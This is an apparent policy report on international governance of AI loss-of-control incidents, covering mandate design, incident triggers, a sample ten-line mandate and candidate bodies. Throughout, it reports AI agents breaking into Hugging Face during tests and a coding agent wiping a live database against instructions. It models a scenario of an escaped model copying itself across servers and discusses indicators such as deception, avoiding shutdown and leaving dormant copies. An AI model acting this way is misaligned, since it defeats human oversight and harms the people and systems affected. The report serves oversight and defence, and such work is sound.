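Adding bodies makes each one less careful, so x rises. If a little less care saves a lot of money, m falls faster than x rises, and the group becomes safer. If m hardly changes, the group becomes less safe, as in the volunteer's dilemma, where the cost of acting is fixed. This suggests overlap is more useful for testing models than for raising an alarm. A basic test is cheap and a thorough one may take months, but accusing a powerful company costs an agency about the same however carefully it does so.

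Bodies may also want different things. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. Each agency has its own policy preferences and chooses how hard to work. Using several agencies can help the leader if all of their aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each can leave the work to the others. The leader may not need duplicates at all if the task can be taken away from an agency that neglects it.

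No such leader exists above states, so nobody can take a task away from a neglectful government. On Ting's reasoning, this strengthens the case for duplicate bodies. India might reasonably doubt that an American agency would promptly warn it about an American company's model, so a second source of warnings would be valuable even if the agency were competent.

### What overlap cannot add

All these calculations assume that every body is looking for the danger. A body whose mandate excludes a risk will nearly always miss it. If only one of five bodies covers the risk, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 30%. If none covers it, the chance is close to 100%, however many bodies there are.

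A long list of institutions can hide this problem. Eleven of the 29 kinds of risk in the 2026 matrix of AI governance instruments had almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments, so overlap among them could not help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. Institutes that wait until just before release to test a model will miss those risks, however many institutes there are. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests.

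A single new duty may therefore achieve more than several new forums. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If the administration enforces this, the US government will depend less on companies' goodwill to learn of them.

Overlap also helps more with detecting dangers than with stopping them, since detection takes only one alert body but stopping a danger may require several to act. If Germany, India and Brazil each have an independent 80% chance of shutting down an escaped model's copies on their own servers in time, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. Needing another body's consent lowers the odds further, and the response isn't complete until the slowest body has acted.

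Letting any single body order a halt would avoid that delay but produce more false alarms. If five independent bodies each wrongly judge a safe model dangerous 5% of the time, at least one will do so 23% of the time. Governments might accept that rate for warnings, which lead only to an investigation, but they would be much less likely to accept it for orders to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

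The order in which bodies work also matters. According to Stan, a senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared their models with partners. That aim was reasonable, but it delayed the British tests until after the American ones. If both institutes had tested at the same time, the second test would have added little delay.

Overlapping powers are most useful when one government refuses to use its own. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market even if the US government does nothing. But if Brazil's government refuses to act against servers in Brazil, no other government has an equivalent power over them.

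## What a narrow mandate for catastrophic AI risk would have to contain

Having several overlapping bodies does not help with a task that none of them is responsible for, so closing a coverage gap starts with writing the task down and assigning it to someone. A narrow mandate does this for one risk, or for a few steps in handling it, and leaves the rest of AI governance unchanged. This requires much less of governments than a central agency would. But the drafters have to make the mandate complete, because no authority above the states will add what they leave out.

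### The parts of a mandate

A usable mandate has seven parts. The table shows what tends to go wrong when one is missing.

| Part | What happens without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A defined risk and trigger | Officials argue about whether the case counts | Aid agencies took four years to activate the clusters in Mozambique |
| Steps of the oversight chain | Everyone assumes that a later step belongs to someone else | Asteroid warnings have an owner, but deflection has none |
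| Powers over states and companies | The owner can only ask | UN humanitarian coordinators cannot tell agencies what to do |
| Access to information | The owner sees what the company chooses to show | OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigators could examine |
| Money and staff | The duty exists only on paper | Cluster leads need not fill a gap if donors don't pay |
| A last-resort duty | A missed step stays missed | None of the G7's four channels has to act first |
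| Someone to answer to | Failure costs the owner nothing | Evaluators in 2007 found no cluster lead that had given up its role for poor work |

Governments will probably be most reluctant to grant the power to give orders, and an owner can do some good without it. The asteroid warning network has no such power, yet its warning reached every UN member promptly. But an escaped AI system's developer and a few cloud companies hold most of the evidence about it, so an owner that cannot give orders needs a strong right to information. Otherwise it would learn about most cases from the press.

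### Choosing the trigger

Two widely used definitions of loss of control classify the same event differently. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a regular review by scientists from many countries, required that there be no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This counts under the Code because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the report's 2025 definition, because people regained control easily. The report's 2026 edition refers to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", according to *AI Loss of Control Incident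 Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. They borrowed a figure for the border between deviation and bounded loss of control from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after inflation). They meant their borders as rough guides.

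The scale is based on 40 loss-of-control scenarios drawn from 130 works on AI risk. Twelve were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, far above the level of damage at which anyone would want an emergency office to start work.

A scale can also use warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. It lists seven indicators, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and sorts the evidence into levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has broken down and corrective measures don't work). Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases in which three or more indicators converge.

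The table applies these definitions to four events. The classifications are approximate, since none of the definitions was written as a legal trigger.

| Event | EU Code | Safety Report, 2026 | $1.4 billion in damage | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent wipes one company's database | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Yes | No | Probably not | 1 or 4 |
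| A model copies itself to servers in three countries; nobody is hurt yet | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably 4 |
| The copies shut down hospitals and power grids | Yes | Probably | Yes | 5 |

Nobody has lost any money in the third row, so a threshold based on damage is useless when a shutdown would be easiest. The EU's definition covers all four events, but it would also cover an enormous number of trivial ones. The warning levels work better, although the Hugging Face case is hard to classify. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it reached a real company with several indicators present, which suggests level 4.

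Triggers based on signs alone would also produce too many alarms. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere in experiments or real use. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that examined more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with chatbots. It found 698 credible incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users don't share. They averaged more than a hundred a month, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. If an office had to treat each one as an emergency, governments would soon stop reading its warnings.

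A better trigger would be a fact that engineers can check within hours, such as a system using computers without permission after its operator has tried and failed to stop it. A trigger that defined escape as a model's weights leaving the developer's computers would miss an agent that rented servers elsewhere and kept sending requests to a model still on the developer's machines. It would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models stayed on OpenAI's own machines. Bollinger and colleagues expect the theft of weights to become less central as agents do more through remote access to models.

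Some dangers will fall outside any trigger. If a criminal gang took over the escaped copies, the copies would be under someone's control, and someone reading the trigger strictly could close the case while the danger grew. Gruetzemacher also counts it as loss of control when a society has depended on AI for so long that it can no longer switch it off. No single event marks that change, so an emergency office would never receive an alarm.

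A fair objection to narrow mandates in general is that each one closes a gap but creates new ones at its boundaries. Widening the definition to cover slow dependence would be a poor answer, because the mandate would then take in most of AI policy. It would be simpler to require the body holding the mandate to refer cases it cannot take to other bodies and publish a list of those that none would accept. Governments would then at least learn where the next gap was.

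### A duty to warn

The smallest of the main designs is a duty to notify other governments of incidents, modeled on the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. Godek and Elmgren propose a two-country version in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. American and Chinese officials would agree on what counts as an incident and how to notify each other, share information routinely, and review each incident afterwards. Subgroups would include companies and cover military systems, which most AI bodies leave out.

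Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. They think such channels last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

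A channel between the United States and China would tell India and Brazil nothing unless one of the two governments chose to share what it learned. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has proposed a wider global compact. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the compact would include an international exchange for reports of incidents, near misses and flaws that testers discover. It would also create an insurance facility, on the theory that insurers would demand strict safety standards before covering a dangerous system.

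A duty to warn covers only one step of the oversight chain and, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, works only if somebody knows there is something to report. Even so, a warning is quite useful when the governments that receive it already have some power to act at home, as Germany, India and Brazil do.

### Controls that every state must adopt

The UN Security Council can create duties for every state at once, without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. It did so in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which it adopted out of fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. The resolution bars states from supporting private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass and enforce laws against such groups. States must also account for dangerous materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports.

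A committee of all the Council's members collects reports on what each state has done. The resolution invites states to help others that lack the necessary laws or resources. It also rules out any interpretation that would conflict with the existing weapons treaties or change the IAEA's responsibilities, which is a useful way to add a mandate without disrupting existing ones.

The results are respectable on paper. According to the UN, 185 of 193 member states had sent a first report by the end of 2024. Those reports were due six months after the vote, so the other eight were about 20 years overdue. The Council set up the committee for two years at most but has kept renewing it, most recently until November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

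The 1540 Committee's tables record national measures but don't assess whether a state complies, according to its *1540 Matrices*. Disputes in the Security Council also hamper its work. In 2025 delegates called for an end to the political deadlock over the committee's work programme and vacant expert posts, the UN reported. In March 2026 only six of the nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report (2026).

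An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every government to pass laws that let it order a cloud company to shut down a system and that make developers and cloud companies report escapes. It would reach India and Brazil as quickly as Germany. But a close copy would have the same gaps as the original. Resolution 1540 makes only general calls to cooperate and does not require a state to warn another when material goes missing. It also has no emergency procedure. Because it is aimed at people and entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", a similar AI resolution would leave out military systems, and lawyers could argue for years about whether escaped software is an "entity".

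The Security Council might not pass such a mandate anyway. Resolution 1540 was not easily adopted, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, and critics objected to 15 states making law for everyone, even though the Acronym Institute calls the resolution's main objective universally endorsed. Rules for frontier AI do not have universal endorsement, and the United States has told the Council that it rejects centralised international control of AI.

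Some room for a deal remains. The United States proposed Resolution 1540, which leaves each government to write and enforce its own laws. Since October 2026, the Trump administration has also told American developers to report security incidents. Washington might give up little by supporting a resolution that obliged other countries to demand the same from their companies.

### Certifying national regulators

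The Security Council can impose duties but rarely punishes a state for neglecting them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing standards through trade instead. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that a country had adopted minimum standards and could reliably enforce them. Aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering have similar arrangements.

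In the version they sketch, national regulators would license three things:

- models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the EU's current threshold for the strictest duties
- companies that train models above a certain amount of computing power
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes

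Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. To be certified, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, but here the punishment would happen by default, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others could follow.

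National regulators would deal directly with companies, which should reduce the fear that inspectors will pass secrets to a rival. A government too small to run such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. The mandate would exclude military AI, because the authors expect progress there to be slow.

Certification is the only one of these designs that penalizes a state for doing nothing. However, it takes effect over months, so withdrawing Brazil's certificate would not stop a server in São Paulo that night. Certification could help in an emergency only through work done beforehand, for example if the certifiers tested whether each regulator could get a rented server switched off within a few hours. Its leverage also depends on who joins. Without the United States and China, the members would have to threaten to ban the products their own companies most want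 to buy.

### Emergency powers agreed in advance

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on binding global rules before a crisis. They propose that each government pass contingency powers now, to start automatically under pre-defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on an AI system and open emergency channels to other countries. Judges would set limits, and transparency rules would guard against misuse.

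AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises and the money to carry it out, instead of only testing and advising. Their international network could host teams of experts who help across borders, probably starting among allies. Diplomats would also draft treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines" that activate particular parts. The paper cites as a precedent a US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful warming gases, which was ready years before countries reached an agreement in 2016.

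The automatic start is the most useful idea here because it avoids an argument over whether to begin. But the paper leaves governments to choose the conditions that trigger it, and a badly chosen condition could shut down a product that millions of people rely on. Gruetzemacher offers a way to limit that danger. For accidents, such as trading agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the halts on stock exchanges. If a system is actively resisting, he recommends steps that someone has to authorise, ranging from closer monitoring to closing networks or, at the extreme, power supplies.

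Giving a testing institute emergency powers could also reduce its access to models. CAISI sees frontier models because companies agree to show them, and a company might show less to an institute that could restrict its product the next day. A government could avoid this by letting the institute assess the danger while a minister or regulator decides. The draft treaties depend on there being a suitable time to sign them after the crisis. Wilkinson and her co-authors call their whole approach second-best.

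### What the designs leave out

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) gives a broader list of eight functions that international bodies might perform: safety research, building consensus on risks and benefits, developing frontier AI, spreading access to it, setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. It groups these into four possible institutions. The first resembles the UN's climate science panel, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has since taken up much of the work proposed for it. The second would set standards and perhaps check compliance, the third would share access to AI, and the fourth would pool safety research.

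None of the eight functions covers emergencies. A body could perform all of them well and still have nobody responsible for responding if a model escaped. Ho and colleagues were writing in 2023 about how to make AI safe and widely useful in ordinary times, so the omission is hardly a fault in their paper. But it shows how a mandate can look comprehensive while leaving out most of the oversight chain.

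The table compares the other four designs part by part.

| Part | US–China notification | Resolution 1540 model | Certification | Crisis powers for institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Still to be negotiated | None; duties are permanent | Computing power, number of chips | Conditions set in advance |
| Steps | Notify, review | Prevent | Prevent, detect | Assess, decide, act at home |
| Powers | None | Binding on states; weak follow-up | Loss of trade | Temporary limits on companies |
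| Information | What the other side shares | States' own reports | Licences and data-centre reports | Data on demand |
| Money and staff | Each government's own | A small expert group | National regulators, shared monitoring | New national funding |
| Last resort | None | None | None | None |
| Answers to | The other government | The Security Council | A board | Courts and the public |

The row for the last-resort duty is empty in every design. Each of them assumes that whoever has a task will perform it.

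### A mandate in ten lines

The sample below combines parts of these designs and adds a last-resort duty. The deadlines are illustrative, and "the Owner" stands for whichever body takes the job.

1. The Owner handles cases in which an AI system escapes the control of the company or state responsible for it and may affect more than one country. It passes other cases on and publishes those that nobody accepts.
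2. A case begins when a developer, cloud company or state has good reason to believe that such a system is using computers without permission and that its operator has failed to stop it. Nobody need have been hurt.
3. Each state makes its developers and cloud companies report a case to the Owner within six hours. It reports its own military systems if they leave the computers of its armed forces.
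4. The Owner warns every state that may be affected within two hours of a credible report. No state can block a warning.
5. Within 12 hours of the report, the Owner tells these states what the system is, where it seems to be running and how to recognise it.
6. The Owner can demand logs, customer records and test results that bear on the case. It cannot demand a model's weights, and it protects trade secrets.
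7. Each state isolates the copies on its territory within 12 hours of the assessment, or publicly explains why it has not. It keeps them isolated until the Owner closes the case.
8. If someone misses a step, the Owner takes it. Where it lacks the power, it asks a named state or the Security Council to act and publishes the request.
9. Member states pay for a permanent staff and an emergency reserve through compulsory dues.
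10. After every case and every yearly exercise, outside inspectors publish who did what and when. Member states can dismiss the Owner's head, and the mandate ends after five years unless a majority renews it.

Several lines copy existing solutions. India, for example, already has a six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents. Compulsory dues avoid the weakness of the IAEA's nuclear security work, which relies mainly on voluntary contributions. Line 6 excludes model weights because governments would otherwise suspect the Owner of collecting their companies' secrets. Line 10 requires only a majority so that a single state cannot end the mandate by withholding consent.

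The powers are deliberately small. The Owner cannot order a company to do anything, and line 7 concerns only the copies of one system. Closing networks or cutting electricity could itself kill people, so those decisions stay with governments.

### The three-country case under the sample mandate

Suppose the American developer discovers that its model is running on one rented server in each of Germany, India and Brazil, and that the number of copies is doubling every six hours.

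| Hours since discovery | What happens under the mandate | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer finds the copies and fails to stop them | 3 |
| 6 | The developer and the cloud companies report | 6 |
| 8 | The Owner warns the three governments | 6 |
| 18 | The Owner sends its first assessment | 24 |
| 30 | Last moment for the three states to isolate the copies | 96 |

Under the EU Code's five-day deadline, the copies would double 20 times, to over three million. Servers and money would run out long before that, but the comparison shows how much the deadline matters. It also shows that the warning is more useful than the assessment. A government that acted at hour 8 would face six copies, and the mandate does not require it to wait until hour 30.

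Discovery is the weak point because all these deadlines start from it. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Line 3 therefore puts the same duty on cloud companies, so that a case can still come to light if one party misses it. This duty would not help with copies on home computers or a company's private machines, which no cloud provider monitors.

The mandate would work in part even if the United States stayed out. German, Indian and Brazilian law applies to data centres in those countries, so the operators would still have to report, and the three governments could still act. The assessment would be slower, since the developer knows best how to recognise its own model. A reliable assessment could also help keep India from blaming Germany for attacks that came from German servers. Wilkinson and her co-authors found that disputes over origins and blame did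 much to damage cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic.

If Brazil refused to act, the Owner could publish the refusal and ask the Security Council to step in, though a veto might prevent that. Other states could block traffic from the Brazilian servers, but the copies there would keep running. Even success in all three countries might not be enough, because Gruetzemacher warns that a resisting system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when governments relax. Line 7 therefore lets the Owner decide when the case is over, even though the Owner could not prove that no copy remained.

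Having an owner could also make everyone else less careful. Developers might spend less on monitoring their own systems, and national regulators might cut staff, assuming the new office would notice any problems. The mandate counters this by leaving duties with set dates to companies and states and giving the Owner mainly the work that falls between them. The yearly exercise would show whether national contacts still answered the phone. The mandate can do less to preserve vigilance that no law requires, such as a rival company's engineers reporting something odd.

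Governments might also use the Owner as a scapegoat. The WHO had a mandate for COVID-19 but no means of enforcing its advice. In 2020 President Trump blamed it for mishandling the pandemic, stopped American payments and began withdrawing the United States from it. The published timeline in line 10 would give the Owner some protection, because anyone could see whether the Owner or a government had caused a delay. But it would do little good if governments struck out the lines that burden them. A body offered line 8 without lines 6, 7 and 9 would have good reason to refuse it, as the IFRC did with shelter.

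## Which bodies could hold the mandate

A body responsible for escaped AI systems would need legal authority, the right members, technical skill, speed and government backing. As of December 2026, every existing candidate lacks at least two of these. Government backing is the easiest to judge, because the main governments stated fairly plainly between September and November what they would accept.

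### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

In September 2026, France used its rotating presidency of the UN Security Council to bring together ministers and the heads of AI companies. The Council had first formally discussed AI in July 2023, but according to the Center on International Cooperation, the 2026 meeting was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

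France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring AI within the Security Council's remit. This is a good argument about misuse, since the Council already requires states to keep biological and chemical weapons from terrorists. It is weaker for loss of control, because an AI agent that escapes by itself may involve no weapon or hostile actor. The Council's freedom to decide what threatens the peace, which it used for Ebola, would be a better basis for acting on loss of control.

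The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, Xinhua reported in Chinese. He asked states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to get better at preventing accidents.

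Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI, but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Both countries therefore want control to remain national, and as permanent members of the UN Security Council, either could veto a binding mandate there.

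China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States took the opposite position. China's call does not show whether it would let outsiders inspect its own companies, and a government can support strong rules at little risk when it expects someone else to block them.

The four invited speakers agreed more than the governments did. Xinhua reported that Bengio, the co-chair of the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, along with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a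 ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of their agents' actions.

Altman and Amodei run the two companies whose agents broke into outside systems that summer, so their support for reporting is significant. But OpenAI and Anthropic need not wait for governments. They could agree now to warn any country within a day of finding out that their agents have affected it.

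### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the US government announced two arrangements with China (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). One is a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the other is a communication channel for incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. The channel therefore rests on statements that each government issued.

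Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the U.S.-China channel, says it should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also wanted the dialogue to cover checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary did not list either subject.

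The channel is still a gain. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so most escapes would probably begin in one of the two countries, and no earlier AI rule required either government to warn the other. But the channel only allows warnings, which is much weaker than requiring them, and it leaves out every other country.

A warning could also do harm if the recipient did not believe it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The risk is greater because Bessent has publicly called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people are using them in cyberattacks. If Beijing reported that one of its models had escaped and was attacking American networks, some officials in Washington would suspect a cover story.

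The boundary with military affairs is also unclear. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An escaped military AI system could fall under either channel, and the staff of each might leave it to the other.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on basic safeguards. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules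 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The clearest result concerned military AI. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise covers systems that commanders use deliberately and would not help with one that had escaped. The governments had also promised a session of the new dialogue by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

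The US and China kept competing even as they held talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the leaders met.

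### Guterres's call in Barbados

On 23 November, at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another.

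He did not specify which body would provide the oversight. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted stronger institutions for responding to AI risks, particularly in poorer countries, and shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called on governments and investors to put more money into building AI capacity in poorer countries.

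Combining safety with access is politically useful. If a mandate only required India or Brazil to isolate escaped copies, they would be paying to contain a danger that probably began elsewhere. More governments would have a reason to join if the mandate also funded the engineers and computers they need for the work.

Trump had already rejected global regulation four days before Guterres spoke. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Two days after the Barbados summit, a UN committee split over Russia's much milder text on civilian AI. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to meet the deadline.

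### Six candidates compared

| Candidate | Legal authority | Members | Technical skill | Speed | Political backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Can bind every UN member | 15 states, five with a veto | No AI staff of its own | Days if members agree, months if they don't | France supports a role for it; the US and Russia want national control |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | 40 experts; every UN member | Strong scientists without access to companies' records | Ten weeks for the panel's brief on the July break-in; the Dialogue meets yearly | Broad among UN members; the US voted against appointing the panel |
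| Network of testing institutes | None | Ten founding members, without China | The strongest of the six | No emergency role | Less certain since the US held back British tests |
| US–China channel | A political promise | Two | Depends on whom each side assigns | Possibly minutes | Both presidents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Depends on its founding agreement | 29 signatories in July 2026 | Untested | Untested | China and the other signatories |
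| Small new body | Whatever its members grant | Whoever joins | Would have to recruit or borrow staff | Hours, with staff on duty day and night | Some interest in Barbados |

The Security Council is the only candidate that could require every state to report escapes and isolate copies, but it would have to delegate the daily work to a committee or office. Support within the Council is also limited. Four members issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Slovenia, which proposed the statement, left the Council that day. Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, so France will be the only one of the four still on the Council in January 2027. The Council seems better suited to being the last resort when a state refuses to act.

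The General Assembly could widen the UN panel's mandate by a vote that no country can veto. But the panel's members are scientists with other jobs, and issuing a warning that names a particular company would endanger the panel's reputation for staying out of politics. Writing a common definition of AI incidents, which Bengio asked for in September, would suit it better. If the panel published a definition and a severity scale, the US and China could use them in their channel, as could the operators of any other warning system, without accepting the UN's authority.

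The testing institutes have the engineers who could recognise an escaped model, but each answers to its own government. India and Brazil were not among the founders of the institutes' international network, so they would depend on a member deciding to warn them. The network could still lend engineers to whichever body is given the mandate.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. It may attract governments that the G7 and the institutes leave out. But the US government would hardly trust a warning desk in Shanghai with details of an American company's failure, and the Chinese government would be just as wary of one in Washington.

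These bodies could in theory pass warnings along a chain. The United States would warn China through the channel, China would warn the other members of its new organisation, and the institutes would warn their own governments. But a warning that must pass through three links, each of which works 90% of the time, would arrive about 73% of the time. Each link also adds delay, and any government along the chain could withhold the warning.

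A small new body could warn every affected country directly. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about five full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. Three seats, say for two engineers and someone who contacts governments, would take about 15 staff. The EU's evaluation unit began enforcement with more than twice as many.

Founding such a body need not take long either. The two asteroid groups first met within about a year of the Chelyabinsk explosion, although the UN committee behind them had spent years preparing. Germany, India and Brazil could start an office without the United States or China, but its assessments would be slower.

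A combination of bodies is probably more realistic than any single candidate. A small office would receive reports and send warnings, and would turn to the Security Council if a government refused to act. It would borrow engineers from the institutes and use the panel's definitions. The US–China channel could continue for matters that the two governments will discuss only with each other. Only the office doesn't exist yet, and it would need funding.

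### Narrow mandates, one agency or the present network

A serious objection from supporters of a single agency is that a small office's warnings may come too late. If nobody can delete every copy of a capable system after it escapes, safety depends on inspecting and licensing such systems while companies are still building them. Bengio asked the Council for licensing in September, according to Stanciuc. A broad agency could also take up unforeseen dangers, as the IAEA did with nuclear terrorism after 2001, while a narrow office would first have to ask its members for a new mandate.

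These supporters would have to show that the United States and China would both let an agency inspect their companies, or that an agency without them could still prevent an escape. Neither looks likely at present. They would also have to explain how a large organisation could act within hours when its members disagree.

The case for narrow mandates rests on what governments have accepted. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but it agreed to an incident channel with China. The notification treaty that followed Chernobyl also required little more of governments than a warning.

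But a designated office may not work, as the UN's early officials for displaced people showed. Supporters of a narrow mandate could test it cheaply with an exercise in which two similar groups of officials face the same simulated escape, one with a designated office and one without. Observers would record how many affected governments received a warning and how long it took. If the office made little difference, or if its existence led other officials to stop looking for trouble, the case for the mandate would be much weaker.

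People who would leave the network alone can point out that many institutions responded to the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having planned it, and that the US and China agreed on a channel within three months. A new office would compete with the existing institutes for a small number of skilled people. Governments might also base its rules on the last incident, and those rules might not fit the next one.

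Those who want to leave the network alone have different aims. Kerry and colleagues at Brookings want many bodies that cooperate actively, whereas the White House mainly wants to prevent any of them from gaining authority over American companies. Both would have to show that the gaps close without anyone assigning the missing tasks. Australia's public waited months to learn of OpenAI's intrusion. A warning within a day or two to the next affected country outside the United States and China would be good evidence for leaving the network alone. If the warning takes months again, Brookings and the White House would need another explanation.

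### Whether political will is the real obstacle

Some critics would say that all three sides are arguing about the wrong thing, because the United States and China could prevent most escapes by regulating their own companies, and no arrangement of international bodies will force them to. Bengio applied the same reasoning to the companies when he told the Council that their race was "the product of choices" and that they could slow down.

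There is strong evidence that a lack of political will explains the gaps in inspections, binding orders and shutdowns more than fragmentation does, because these powers would limit powerful states or their companies. The United States, for example, has said repeatedly that it does not want an international inspectorate.

It explains the missing warnings less well. Australia is an American ally, and warning it early about its health statistics would have done Washington almost no harm. The G7 governments broadly agree with one another, so they also had little reason to leave their four channels without a lead. In both cases, nobody was responsible for giving a warning.

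The two explanations are also connected. Officials with no responsibility for a danger have little reason to press their ministers about it. When a shock does create political will, an existing office can act on it immediately.

Supporters of a mandate need to show that assigning a body to handle warnings changes what governments do even when their interests stay the same. If the real problem is a lack of political will, as critics argue, then willing governments should already be warning one another promptly without such a body, and critics need evidence that they do.

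Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name a contact point on each side and publish a definition of an incident without a treaty or a new institution. If they are unwilling to do even that, the critics will have a stronger case.
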